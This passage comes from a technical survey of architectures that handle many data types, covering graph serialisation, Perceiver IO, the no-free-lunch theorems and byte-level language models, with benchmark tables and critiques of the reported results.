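| DBLP (academic networks) | 89.6 | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| COIL-DEL (image graphs) | 91.5 | 74.1 | 89.6 |
| QM9 (small molecules) | 0.077 | 0.122 | 0.071 |
| ZINC (drug-like molecules) | 0.116 | 0.241 | 0.131 |
| AqSol (solubility) | 0.712 | 0.648 | 0.609 |

The paper claims state-of-the-art results on 14 datasets but gives scores for 13. The large transformer beat all eight graph models on 11 of these and lost on ZINC and COIL-DEL. In a wider comparison on ZINC, two other specialised models had errors of 0.073 and 0.078, little more than half the transformer's. The small transformer came first on only five of the 13 datasets. Much of the lead therefore depends on model size.

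The headline scores also use whichever path worked best on each dataset. Guo and colleagues report every path for ten datasets. The best path for each dataset beats the graph models on eight of the ten, while the default frequency-guided circuit beats them on six. They also list settings for a pretraining stage in which the transformer restores masked tokens, but they report no control without pretraining, so it is unclear how much that stage contributes.

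### How much the path and the merging matter

The next table shows the large transformer's results on three datasets with different ways of writing the graph. Each cell gives the result with merging, then without. Colors-3 is an artificial task of counting the nodes of a particular colour. The depth-first list names each node once and leaves out the edges. The "postman" route is the shortest one that covers every edge at least once.

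| Way of writing the graph | molhiv (higher is better) | ZINC (lower is better) | Colors-3 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first list of nodes | 76.0 / 79.1 | 0.446 / 0.705 | 99.9 / 100.0 |
| Eulerian circuit, arbitrary choices | 84.5 / 81.0 | 0.164 / 0.160 | 38.9 / 44.7 |
| Eulerian circuit, guided by frequency | 87.4 / 81.3 | 0.131 / 0.171 | 41.0 / 45.3 |
| Postman route | 86.9 / 81.2 | 0.141 / 0.145 | 36.9 / 45.9 |

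Covering the edges matters most on ZINC, where the node list has more than three times the error of the guided circuit. Guiding the circuit by frequency helps on molhiv and ZINC only when merging follows, which suggests that it helps mainly by placing common fragments in the same order each time, so that byte-pair encoding can find them. On ZINC, the benefit of merging levelled off after about 1,000 merges.

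The ranking reverses on Colors-3 because a circuit passes through the same node several times, which makes nodes hard to count. The string for acetic acid, for example, contains five Cs, although the molecule has two carbons. When Guo and colleagues trained the transformer to count the carbons in ZINC molecules, it was right 21.6% of the time with the guided circuit and 83.4% with the node list. The choice of path is therefore an inductive bias too, and the best choice depends on the question.

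### Large networks, numerical features and new domains

The graphs in these tests are small, averaging from 4 nodes in the Twitter dataset to 284 in a protein dataset. The circuit for a network with a million links would have about four million symbols. Merging might reduce that to 400,000 tokens, but the larger transformer accepts at most 8,192. Writing the circuit took 4 to 30 seconds per million nodes on a single processor thread, so it is not the bottleneck.

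The alternative for large networks is to sample them. *To Learn is to Wander* (2026) applies one model to many graphs by giving it random walks, which are sequences of nodes where a randomly chosen link leads from each node to the next. A limited number of walks can miss much of a dense graph. On one dense dataset, using eight times as many walks raised accuracy from 48.7% to 52.1%. The Pangaea model, which a later section covers, needs no path because it writes a graph as triplets that each pair an anchor node with a neighbour.

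Byte-pair encoding also needs a finite alphabet. Elements and bond types provide one, but electric charges and distances have to be rounded to a fixed set of values, which loses information. Predicting a property of a single node is also awkward, because merging may have absorbed that node into a larger token.

The greatest uncertainty is whether a model can transfer what it learns from one kind of graph to another. Each dataset in the study has its own labels, pattern frequencies and merges, and the transformer is trained separately on each. A token for a benzene ring, for example, has no counterpart in a network of co-authors. Guo and colleagues suggest that one model could learn graphs from different fields as if they were different languages, but they don't test this. So far they have shown only that many kinds of graph can share an architecture.

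He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UniGraph2*, tackle the mismatch in features directly. They pass each node's text through a language model and its pictures through a vision transformer, both already trained and kept frozen, and average the results. Every node then has a vector x of the same length, whichever graph it comes from. Several small networks, called experts, adjust that vector:

e = Σ αₖ Eₖ(x)

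where Eₖ is the k-th expert and the weights αₖ depend on x, so a product and a social-media user can go through different experts. A graph neural network then combines each node with its neighbours. In pretraining, the model hides the features of about 75% of the nodes and learns to restore them, with a separate output network for each field. He and colleagues report better transfer to new graphs than earlier models achieved. The approach suits products and web pages, which come with text and pictures. An atom's charge or the length of a road has no ready-made encoder of that kind.

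## One architecture for any array: Perceiver and Perceiver IO

The methods described so far change the data to suit an existing model. In 2021, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, changed the model instead. Their architecture, the Perceiver, accepts any array, meaning a list of vectors with one for each pixel, byte, sound sample or piece in a game. A standard transformer also accepts such a list, but large images require too much computation unless they are cut into patches. The researchers wanted to avoid the assumption about neighbouring pixels that patches introduce.

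### Reading a large input with a few vectors

The Perceiver does most of its computation on a few hundred learned vectors, called latents. The first version could only sort inputs into categories. *Perceiver IO* (Jaegle, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) extended it to outputs of any shape. This version has three steps.

1. Read. The latents Z supply the queries, and the input X supplies the keys and values: Z′ = softmax(Q(Z) K(X)ᵀ / √d) V(X). This is cross-attention, or attention between two different arrays. Each latent ends up with a weighted average over the whole input.
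2. Process. The latents go through many layers of ordinary attention among themselves.
3. Write. The designer supplies one query vector for each output wanted. Each query attends to the latents and returns one output.

With M inputs, N latents, L processing layers and O outputs, the number of comparisons is

MN + LN² + ON

Reading an image of 50,176 pixels into 512 latents takes 25.7 million comparisons. The 48 processing layers that Jaegle and colleagues used for images add 12.6 million, and a single output adds 512. The total is about 38 million, against 121 billion for 48 layers of full attention among the pixels. Each extra processing layer adds the same number of comparisons whatever the size of the image.

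The saving looks smaller against models that use patches or convolutions. Perceiver IO reached 79.0% accuracy at sorting ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, using 407 billion arithmetic operations per image. A vision transformer reached 77.9% with 55 billion, and ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, reached 78.6% with 4.1 billion.

### Scrambled photographs

The DeepMind researchers tested how much each architecture depends on the layout of an image by shuffling the pixels of every ImageNet image in the same way. Before shuffling, they attached a description of its original position to each pixel, so all the information needed to undo the shuffle was still there. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of models trained on each version.

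| Model | Normal order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 73.5 | 39.4 |
| Vision transformer, 16 × 16 patches | 76.7 | 61.7 |
| Perceiver | 78.0 | 78.0 |

Shuffling the pixels did not change the Perceiver's score because a weighted average is the same in any order. The other two models scored lower because they start by combining pixels in squares, 7 by 7 for ResNet-50 and 16 by 16 for the vision transformer. After the shuffle, each square holds pixels from all over the picture, and the position labels did not make up for that.

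The Perceiver still received spatial information in this experiment through the position labels, so the result does not show that it can do without it. The labels are sine and cosine waves of the pixel's row and column, called Fourier features. Jaegle and colleagues measured how much such information helps by training Perceiver IO on ImageNet in three ways. With a learned vector for each pixel, which starts out random, with no information about the grid, accuracy was 72.7%. Fourier features raised it to 79.0%, and a small convolutional step before the reading stage raised it to 82.1%. Building in facts about images therefore added about nine points.

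After pretraining on 300 million other photographs, the model scored 84.5% with Fourier features and 86.4% with the convolutional step. This narrowed the gap from 3.1 points to 1.9, though the pretrained model was configured differently. Extra data had similarly helped the vision transformer catch up with convolutional networks.

*An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) later tested the effect of swapping pairs of pixels within a set distance before cutting the image into patches. It found that the patches impose a stronger assumption of locality than the position embeddings do. It concludes that vision models can work without this assumption, but that it remains highly useful in practice.

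### Text, motion, sound and a strategy game

For language, Jaegle and colleagues compared Perceiver IO with BERT, a transformer that learns by restoring hidden words. They gave the models either tokens or the raw bytes of the text and scored the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Model | Input | Layers | Operations (billions) | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 512 tokens | 12 | 109 | 81.1 |
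| Perceiver IO | 512 tokens | 26 | 119 | 81.2 |
| BERT, cut down | 2,048 bytes | 6 | 130 | 71.5 |
| Perceiver IO | 2,048 bytes | 26 | 113 | 81.0 |
| Perceiver IO, larger | 2,048 bytes | 40 | 241 | 81.8 |

Perceiver IO performed almost as well without a tokeniser as with one. Its ten-point lead over BERT on bytes is harder to interpret because the two models differed so much in size. Bytes make the sequence four times as long, so attention needs 16 times as many comparisons. To make BERT use no more computation than Perceiver IO, Jaegle and colleagues shrank it to 20 million parameters, while Perceiver IO had 201 million. The result shows that the latents make bytes practical to process, but not that a full-sized BERT would fail on them. Later models that read raw bytes use other ways to shorten the sequence.

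The training task also still relied on some knowledge of language. It hid whole words, using spaces to find their boundaries, which would not work for Chinese.

On optical flow, which means estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames, Perceiver IO had an average error of 2.42 pixels on the harder version of Sintel, an animated film, compared with 2.57 for the specialised network RAFT. On KITTI, which consists of real driving scenes, RAFT had the lower error, at 4.23 pixels compared with 4.98 for Perceiver IO. Specialised networks for this task explicitly compare neighbourhoods and refine their estimates in stages, while Perceiver IO has no built-in mechanism for either.

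Perceiver IO also replaced a transformer in AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the strategy game StarCraft II, that compared 512 units in the game with one another. With 32 latents, the system still won 87% of games against the same computer opponent, and the replacement needed 0.93 billion operations instead of the transformer's 3.3 billion.

In the hardest test, the model encoded video, sound and a category label in one set of latents and had to reconstruct all three. The input had 50,657 elements and the output more than 800,000. Because each output depends only on its own query and the latents, Jaegle and colleagues could train on a small random sample of outputs at a time. In one setting the model recovered the right label, out of 700, for 10.2% of clips. Giving the label more weight in training raised accuracy to 45%, but video quality fell from about 24 decibels to 20.7. The modalities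 competed for the latents, and the training objective determined which one the model reconstructed well, much as in the experiments of Khandelwal and colleagues with discrete tokens.

### What remained specific to each modality

Perceiver IO kept one architecture across these tasks, but the designers still made choices for each kind of data.

| Task | Input elements | Position information | Output queries |
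|---|---|---|---|
| Text from bytes | 2,048 bytes | Learned vector per position | Learned vector per position |
| ImageNet | 50,176 pixels | Waves in two dimensions | One learned vector |
| Optical flow | 182,528 pixels, each with its 3 × 3 surroundings | Waves in two dimensions | The pixel's colours and position |
| Video, sound and label | 50,657 patches and a label | Waves in three dimensions for video, one for sound | Position, plus a marker for the modality |
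| StarCraft II | 512 units | None | The unit's own features |

Much of the modality-specific encoding thus moved from the layers to the vectors attached to the data. Preprocessing also remained, since video and sound still went in as patches. On AudioSet, a collection of labelled clips, the original Perceiver scored higher with spectrograms (43.6 mean average precision) than with raw sound (42.4).

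Jaegle and colleagues also trained separate weights for each task, except in the eight language tasks and the video experiment. Perceiver IO therefore addresses the first kind of failure to transfer, in which a model can't accept the data. It provides no evidence on the second kind, because they did not test whether weights learned from photographs help with text. Testing that requires a transformer with weights shared across modalities.

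### What became of the design

DeepMind's Hierarchical Perceiver, or *HiP* (Carreira, Koppula and colleagues, 2022), put some locality back into the architecture. The researchers noted that Fourier features must be designed separately for one, two or three dimensions and take up a lot of memory, with a 32-frame video needing 13 gigabytes before any computation. HiP instead learns short position vectors of 16 or 32 numbers. These worked poorly when the model trained only on class labels, but slightly outperformed Fourier features when it first learned to fill in images with 85% of the pixels hidden.

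The Hierarchical Perceiver also splits the flattened input into consecutive groups, each with its own latents, and merges the results in stages. For an image, one group is 14 rows of pixels. At ordinary resolution it trained 3.7 times as fast as Perceiver IO, and it reached 81.0% accuracy on ImageNet. The gain depends on neighbours in the flattened list also being neighbours in the data, which is roughly true for images, sound and text. Shuffling the pixels would scatter neighbouring pixels across groups, so the order of the input now matters.

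Reading pixels directly no longer requires latents. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) fed all 50,176 pixels of an image as separate tokens to a network built on Mamba, an alternative to attention whose computation grows only in proportion to sequence length. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 82.6% with 16 by 16 patches to 84.6% with single pixels. But Mamba processes tokens in sequence, so the order of the pixels matters, unlike in Perceiver.

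Later models have reused the reading step, as a component for inputs of varying size, more than the whole architecture. In *Deep operator learning for efficient sampling from invariant measures* (2026), a few latents read measurements from any number of sensors. *MUNITE* (2026), a system that generates one modality from others, keeps a separate stream for each modality and uses a set of latents to collect information from all of them. The bottleneck may drop detail, however. *MERP* (2026), a system for recognising several emotions at once, adds training terms because the standard design does not ensure that the latents keep separate evidence for each emotion.

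Perceiver IO also performs less well with few examples. *Neural Attentive Circuits* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2022) replaced the all-to-all attention among latents with sparse, learned connections and beat Perceiver IO by about 10% when adapting to new image classes from a handful of examples. In *HyperTransport* (2026), which had 32 samples per concept, a version using Perceiver IO did not meaningfully outperform a plain feed-forward network.

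### Does every kind of data need its own architecture?

The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results from the 1990s, seem to rule out a single architecture for everything. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. A learning algorithm is any rule that predicts each morning from the ones before, even a silly one that always expects the opposite of yesterday. Every such rule is right all three times in one history, wrong once in three histories, wrong twice in three and wrong all three times in one. If all eight histories are equally likely, every rule has an average error of one half.

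This implies that an algorithm working from data alone must have some inductive bias. People often cite it as a reason to design a model for each problem, but that stronger argument depends on the histories being equally likely, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) expresses an algorithm's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function. Performance is good when the algorithm favours the functions that actually occur.

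Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the functions that occur in practice are simple. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. The chance that a random string has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself is at most 1 in 524,288. Real data are much more compressible. A file of Amazon reviews compressed to 393 megabytes, but to 837 megabytes after shuffling. Much of its structure therefore lay in its order.

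The same idea gives a limit on how badly a trained model can do on new data. With probability 1 − δ,

error on new data ≤ error in training + √[ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

where n is the number of training examples and K is the length of the compressed model in bits. If a model compresses to 1,000 bits and has 20,000 examples, its error on new data will, with 99% probability, be at most about 13 points higher than in training. The formula contains nothing about the modality.

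To test this across domains, Goldblum and colleagues turned tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into pictures, with one feature per pixel and zeros for padding, and trained a small convolutional network on them. This is close to the worst encoding for a table, because the order of its columns is arbitrary. The network still learned to predict the labels, and the theoretical limit on its error, computed from its compressed size, came close to its actual error. A preference for simple functions therefore explains most of its success. But they didn't compare the network with decision trees, so the experiment shows that a mismatched architecture can learn from tables, but not that it learns as well as a suitable one.

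They also propose a single learner for small and large datasets. It mixes the outputs of a small convolutional network and a vision transformer, with a penalty for relying on the transformer, and it did well at both sizes. It is a single learner only in a loose sense, because it contains a specialised image network.

In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) accept a bias towards simplicity as the solution but find a gap in the argument. Simplicity depends on the language the programs are written in, and any preference counts as simplicity in some language. Experience can't settle the choice of language, because learning a bias from past problems is itself a learning problem, to which the theorem also applies. They propose favouring programs that are short given all the information already available. A specialised method's advantage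 over the ideal general learner is then limited to the amount of extra information its code contains about the data.

Specifying how a photograph's 50,176 pixels were shuffled takes about 711,000 bits. ImageNet's 1.3 million training labels carry about 10 bits each, or 13 million in all, so an ideal learner could learn the reordering from a small share of that information. With only 1,000 images, the labels would carry 10,000 bits, and knowing the layout in advance would provide far more information than the labels. Actual networks fall well short of this ideal. ResNet-50 lost 34 points of accuracy on the shuffled images, even with the full training set and the position of every pixel.

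## Raw bytes as the common input

Perceiver IO performed almost as well on text given as raw bytes as on text given as tokens. Several groups have since proposed using raw bytes for every kind of data. A byte is a number from 0 to 255, and every computer file is already a sequence of bytes, whether it holds a novel, a photograph or a song. A lookup table with 256 entries could therefore replace a language model's 128,000-entry table, a vision transformer's patch matrix and the special layers for sensor readings. It would have an entry for every byte in any file.

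### Writing measurements as bytes

A text file needs no conversion, but measurements first have to become whole numbers. Furfaro (2026), in *Kairos*, gives a rule for this as part of the design of a model for six modalities. For a value x between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the rule computes

q = 65,535 × (x − l) / (u − l)

as a whole number and writes it as two digits in base 256:

first byte = ⌊q / 256⌋, second byte = q mod 256

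where ⌊ ⌋ drops the fraction and mod gives the remainder.

A sound sample of 0.5 lies three quarters of the way up the range from −1 to 1, so q is 0.75 × 65,535, or 49,151 after dropping the fraction. That equals 191 × 256 + 255, so the sample becomes the bytes 191 and 255. The next value the rule can represent, about 0.00003 higher, has a q of 49,152, or 192 × 256 + 0, so its bytes are 192 and 0.

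The two samples are almost identical, yet they have no byte in common. Numbers in tables written as text had the same problem. In a byte model, 191 and 192 are separate entries in a lookup table, unrelated when training starts. The model has to learn that they are neighbours, and also that 255 is next to 0 when the first byte goes up by one. The training objective ignores distance here too, so if the correct byte is 191, it penalizes a guess of 192 as much as a guess of 7.

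A byte's meaning also depends on its source, since 65 is the letter A in a text file and a dark shade in a photograph. Furfaro therefore gives each byte a second label, its family, which marks its role. Structural markers show where a row of pixels or a video frame ends.

| Modality | Content of the bytes | Structural markers | Families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Characters | None | 1 |
| Image | Red, green and blue values, row by row | End of row | 3 |
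| Video | Images in sequence | End of row, end of frame | The same 3 |
| Audio | Samples, 2 bytes each | Every 16,000 samples | 2 |
| Lidar (laser scans) | Position and intensity of each point, 2 bytes per number | Every 32 points | 8 |
| Control signals | A machine's actions and states, 2 bytes each | Stretches with states only | 4 |

With the markers, the vocabulary has only 290 entries, but much of the modality-specific design remains outside it. Designers still have to choose the families, the markers and the limits l and u for each modality. Kairos also groups bytes into patches of 3, 9, 27 or 81, and one configuration assigns text to the short patches and video to the long ones. The byte sequence also does not preserve the two-dimensional layout of an image. In an image 224 pixels wide, a pixel and the one directly below it are 673 positions apart.

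### The first models to read files

*Bytes Are All You Need* (2023) introduced Apple's ByteFormer, a transformer that classifies images and sound clips from the bytes of their files. The same architecture and training settings worked for several image and audio formats. In uncompressed formats, ByteFormer learned similar embeddings for neighbouring byte values, so a model can learn at least some of the closeness that the lookup table does not encode. It was also more accurate when the byte order kept nearby parts of the data together, so locality, the assumption built into image patches, still mattered.

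ByteFormer learned from labelled examples. A model can instead learn to predict the next byte, which needs no labels and works on any file. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) explains how this kind of prediction is connected to compression. If a model gives the byte that actually comes next a probability p, a suitable code can store that byte in about −log₂ p bits. A byte predicted with probability 1/2 takes about one bit. A model that gives all 256 values equal probability needs 8 bits per byte, so it doesn't compress the file at all. The average number of bits per byte is the ordinary next-token training loss in different units, so a model that predicts better also compresses better. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) showed in experiments that language models work as general-purpose compressors.

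Bits per byte can be measured on any file, but it gives every byte equal weight. In the two-byte sound sample, the first byte carries the rough level and the second adds a correction of less than 0.008. In a real recording, the second byte of each sample is probably close to random, so any model would need nearly 8 bits to encode it. Half of the training signal would go to detail that hardly anyone can hear.

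*Beyond Language Models* (2024) trained a model, bGPT, to predict the next byte in many kinds of data, including media files and records of a computer processor's internal states. The paper reports that bGPT performed comparably to specialised models without modality-specific design choices, and that knowledge transferred between modalities. Because long byte sequences require a lot of computation, it used only short audio clips and low-resolution images. Egli, Manica and Born (2025), in *Multiscale Byte Language Models*, point out, however, that pretraining bGPT on text made it worse at image tasks.

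bGPT did much worse in a later test on ordinary photographs. In *ByteAction*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to recognise 40 human actions, such as riding a horse, from JPEG files of up to 50,000 bytes, and damaged some of the bytes. Their own model, also called ByteAction, is a version of ByteFormer trained on damaged files. The table gives accuracy in per cent; guessing would score about 2.5.

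| Model | Input | Intact files | 12% of bytes damaged | 30% of bytes damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny (convolutional) | Pixels | 87.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Vision transformer | Pixels | 83.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ByteFormer | File bytes | 61.3 | 53.4 | 25.6 |
| ByteAction | File bytes | 62.0 | 59.3 | 50.6 |
| bGPT | File bytes | 6.5 | 4.9 | 4.2 |

On intact files, the models that read pixels were more than 20 points ahead of ByteFormer, though some of the difference may be because ByteFormer was in its smallest configuration. Reading bytes is useful when files are damaged. The pixel models failed on those files because standard software could open at most about 1% of them, and Li and colleagues counted every unopened file as an error.

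bGPT hardly learned the task at all. Li and colleagues blame its general-purpose architecture, but they started ByteFormer from weights trained on ImageNet and describe no such head start for bGPT. The result may therefore reflect missing image pretraining as much as an unsuitable design.

### Questions about pictures

Egli, Manica and Born, at IBM, ran the first test of a byte model on questions about images. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple 3D shapes, with questions such as what shape the tiny brown thing is. Models normally receive a picture through an image encoder, a network that turns pixels into vectors. This model instead received the bytes of the picture and the question as a single sequence, and it answered by predicting one more byte, which stood for one of 28 answers.

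A full CLEVR picture has 460,800 bytes, which made up more than 99.9% of the input. A model that read the full input reached 44% accuracy after a sixth of a pass through the training data. Most experiments used a shorter sequence of 8,192 bytes, so the picture had to be greatly reduced to fit. The table compares three of these models, all transformers with 360 million parameters, with two older baselines. "Exists" questions ask whether an object is present, and "attribute" questions ask for a property such as its shape.

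| Model | All questions | Exists | Count | Compare numbers | Attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, question only | 46.8 | 61.1 | 41.7 | 69.0 | 36.8 |
| Baseline, question and picture | 52.3 | 65.2 | 43.7 | 66.0 | 49.2 |
| Bytes, picture cut to 8 colours | 52.1 | 69.0 | 39.7 | 62.2 | 44.6 |
| Bytes, all colours | 50.0 | 65.3 | 38.3 | 63.6 | 38.3 |
| Bytes, JPEG file | 49.1 | 68.7 | 39.0 | 59.8 | 38.1 |

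The best byte model matched the 2016 baseline that processes the image with a convolutional network. That is a real achievement for a model with no image encoder and no information about rows and columns, but the baseline is only 5.5 points better than one given only the question. The byte models did worse than this question-only baseline on counting and comparing numbers. They did best at detecting whether an object was present, which doesn't require relating distant parts of the image. Egli and colleagues suspect that the row-by-row order makes such relations hard to learn.

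Egli and colleagues also found that models pretrained on the bytes of old Project Gutenberg books did better on CLEVR than the same models starting from random weights. They present this as the opposite of bGPT's negative transfer, but the two tasks differ. CLEVR questions are written in English, so a model pretrained on thousands of books starts out better at processing them. The gain could come entirely from the questions, with no transfer to the pictures. Testing the models on classifying CLEVR pictures without any text would show whether pretraining also helps with the pictures.

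### The cost of long sequences

Processing text as bytes instead of tokens multiplies the number of comparisons in attention by about 21. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, processing bytes instead of patches multiplies it by about 590,000. Perceiver IO avoided this increase with its latents, and most later byte models avoid it by grouping the bytes.

Egli and colleagues group bytes into patches of fixed size at several levels. Their largest model reads 5 million bytes at once. Its first network processes 1,000 vectors, each summarising 5,000 bytes. A second network divides each 5,000-byte stretch into 200 patches of 25 bytes, and a third predicts the individual bytes within each patch. The first network uses Mamba, but if all three used attention, one layer of each would take about 166 million comparisons in total, against 25 trillion for one attention layer over all the bytes. However,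 a model without patches did better whenever the sequence was short enough for it to fit in memory.

Fixed patches ignore where words begin and end. Eight-byte patches split "My grandma makes the best apple pie." into "My grand", "ma makes", " the bes", "t apple " and "pie." *From Bytes to Ideas* (Videau, Youbi Idrissi et al., 2025) instead cuts at spaces, then groups the words in twos and fours. Its four-level model scored 73.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a story, against 70.2% for a similar model trained on the same text with ordinary tokens. The four-level model used about a quarter more computation. Like the hidden-word training of Perceiver IO, the rule depends on spaces between words, which sound files don't have.

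### Chunks that the model chooses

Two other designs choose the groups, or chunks, from the data. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, describe both. The Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT, uses a small separate language model to measure how uncertain each next byte is. The measure is the entropy,

H = −Σ p(b) log₂ p(b)

where p(b) is the predicted probability of byte b and the sum runs over all 256 values. After "grandm" the next letter is almost certain, so H is close to zero. At the start of a new word many letters are possible and H is high, so BLT starts a new chunk there. H-Net has no separate model. It compares the internal vectors of each byte and the one before it, starts a chunk where they differ strongly, and learns this comparison during training along with everything else. In both designs a large transformer then processes one vector per chunk, and a small network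 turns its output back into bytes.

Both have matched models with ordinary tokens trained with the same amount of computation. But companies that build leading language models keep improving their data and methods, and a byte model trained from scratch has to repeat all of that work. Minixhofer and colleagues therefore converted an existing model, Olmo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, into a byte model called Bolmo.

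1. Each byte gets an embedding. Bolmo adds the embedding of the longest token in Olmo's old vocabulary that ends at that byte.
2. A light recurrent layer, which reads the sequence in order, mixes in information from earlier bytes.
3. A boundary predictor compares the vector e of byte t with that of the next byte:

   score = ½ (1 − cos(W e(t+1), V e(t)))

   where W and V are learned matrices and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If the score is above a threshold, the chunk ends at byte t.
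4. The vector of the last byte in each chunk goes through Olmo's transformer.
5. Four more light layers predict the next byte and whether it ends a chunk.

Step 3 looks one byte ahead because the end of a word is often impossible to recognise otherwise. After "apple", the next byte could be a space or the "s" of "apples". Ordinary tokenisers have access to the whole text before they split it, but earlier byte models placed boundaries using only the bytes so far. With one byte of lookahead, Bolmo reproduced Olmo's token boundaries more than 99% of the time.

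The first stage of training froze Olmo's transformer and trained the new parts to imitate its old input and output. The second stage trained the whole model on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, less than 1% of a usual pretraining budget. Bolmo scored slightly below Olmo on most kinds of task. It was clearly weaker in mathematics (48.9% against 55.3%) and slightly ahead in programming (40.7% against 39.5%). On CUTE, a test of spelling and editing words, it scored 78.6% against Olmo's 56.9%.

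One CUTE task, for instance, is to add an "l" after every "t" in "little". A model that reads "little" as a single token never sees its letters, but byte models don't always do better. BLT and two other byte models of similar size scored between 50.8% and 54.2%, below Olmo. Bolmo's training data included 75 million tokens of exercises like those in CUTE. These exercises alone don't explain its lead over Olmo, because Olmo still did worse after further training on the same data. A model still has to learn such tasks, but seeing the letters seems to help it learn them sooner.

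None of this work on learned chunks tested images or sound. The designs also depart from a 256-entry vocabulary. Bolmo keeps the embeddings of Olmo's entire vocabulary, and BLT has large tables for sequences of several bytes. With those tables, BLT's nominally 1-billion-parameter model has 4.53 billion parameters.

### Equal size or equal computation

In *Byte Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues tested whether the grouping is necessary at all. They trained flat byte models and comparable models with a 49,152-token vocabulary, all from random weights, and gave the byte models two aids. For the first 30% of training, each input position averages the embeddings of four consecutive bytes, and the model predicts the next four together. Over the whole run, this lets it read 1.9 times as much text in the same number of training positions. The second aid adds entries to each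 byte's embedding for the last five to eight bytes as a group, taken from tables with 131,072 slots.

They fitted the error L of each type of model, in bits per byte, with the formula

L = E + A M^(−α) + B V^(−β)

where M is the computation per token, V is the amount of text in bytes, and the other symbols are constants. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. From these fits they compared the best byte model and the best token model in two ways. With the same number of parameters, the byte models had the lower error. With the same amount of computation, the token models always did.

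Both results follow from the length of the sequence. A byte model runs its layers about four times as often over the same text, so it uses each parameter more. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by running the token models' layers four times as well. This closed most of the gap in error, and on 21 sets of questions the repeated token models beat the ordinary byte models at every size. Much of the byte models' advantage at equal size therefore comes from extra computation, which token models can also do.

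The two aids also matter. Without them, the estimate of E was 0.874 for bytes and 0.859 for tokens. With them, it was 0.815 for bytes and 0.846 for tokens. At a fixed computing budget, the best byte models were smaller than the best token models and were trained on about 3.2 times as much text per parameter. That would be a disadvantage for any modality where data are scarce, although the study fitted only text.

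Bytes are much better for tasks that require handling individual letters. The table gives percentage scores for 3-billion-parameter models. Before the CUTE tests, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on a mixture that included CUTE-style exercises.

| Test | Tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE, average of 19 tasks | 80.83 | 99.93 |
| Swapping letters in real words | 18.0 | 100.0 |
| Swapping letters in random strings | 89.5 | 100.0 |
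| Swapping whole words | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| Average of 21 question sets | 56.8 | 58.6 |
| OCRBench (reading text in images) | 34.7 | 42.4 |
| TextVQA (questions about text in images) | 50.8 | 55.4 |

The token model could swap letters in random strings but rarely in real words. A tokeniser cuts an unfamiliar string into short pieces, often single letters, but encodes a common word as one token. This hides the word's spelling, which the task requires, and fine-tuning on similar exercises did not make up for it. This is some of the clearest evidence in the debate that an encoding can limit what a model does, though it concerns a choice within text rather than a difference between modalities.

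The image results are limited evidence about bytes as a common format, because both models received each picture through SigLIP2, a pretrained image encoder that Wang and colleagues kept frozen. Only the text around the picture came in as bytes. The byte model's lead on text in images therefore probably comes from writing out the answer letter by letter. On more general questions about images, the two models were about equal.

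Wang and colleagues also found that the byte model forms its own chunks. When it copied a string of words with no spaces between them, the middle layers kept attending to a few positions near the ends of the words. In a 28-layer model, they then averaged the input to layers 21 to 27 over chunks, leaving a quarter as many vectors, without retraining. The byte model's results barely changed, but the same treatment seriously harmed the token model. A flat transformer can apparently learn the grouping that BLT and H-Net build in.

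Most bytes are also easy to predict. The byte model needed less than 0.1 bits each for 56.6% of them, and the hard ones were mostly at the start of chunks. A small model can therefore predict the easy stretches for the large one to check. In a simulation, the large model accepted about 9.5 bytes per check whether the text was in bytes or tokens, so generating text one byte at a time need not make a model much slower.

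### Six modalities on paper, one sentence in practice

Kairos comes closest to the original proposal because it has a byte format for all six modalities, but Furfaro has so far tested it only on text. In most of the tests, the training data were 16 copies of a single 440-byte string, "the quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" repeated ten times, cut to 128 tokens. The networks were tiny, with about 2 to 8 million parameters. They had to restore bytes that had been replaced with random ones, and they were tested on the training data.

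After 600 training steps, the lowest loss ranged from 0.018 to 0.354 depending on how the bytes were grouped, and after 3,000 steps it was about 0.001. The network can therefore memorise the string. It can also copy a corrupted letter from elsewhere in the sequence, which contains nearly three copies of the sentence, usually with the letter intact in another copy. With 63 different sentences instead of one, the loss after 600 steps was still about 2.3. Furfaro presents the tests as checks that the software trains at all, and states that they provide no evidence about generalisation or other modalities.

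The planned next step is to train on about 640,000 rows of text, with and without 6,336 rows of multimodal data, and compare the error on text. The comparison would show whether sharing one byte vocabulary with pictures and sound helps or harms the learning of text, but a small effect would be easy to miss because there are about a hundred times more rows of text than of multimodal data.

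## Images and sound as discrete tokens in a language model's vocabulary

Byte models keep every detail of a file but must process very long sequences. A codebook tokeniser produces shorter sequences but loses some detail. It is a separate network that represents each block of an image, or each short stretch of sound, by the number of one entry in a learned list called the codebook. A language model can process that number just as it processes the number of a word piece.

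### How a codebook tokeniser works

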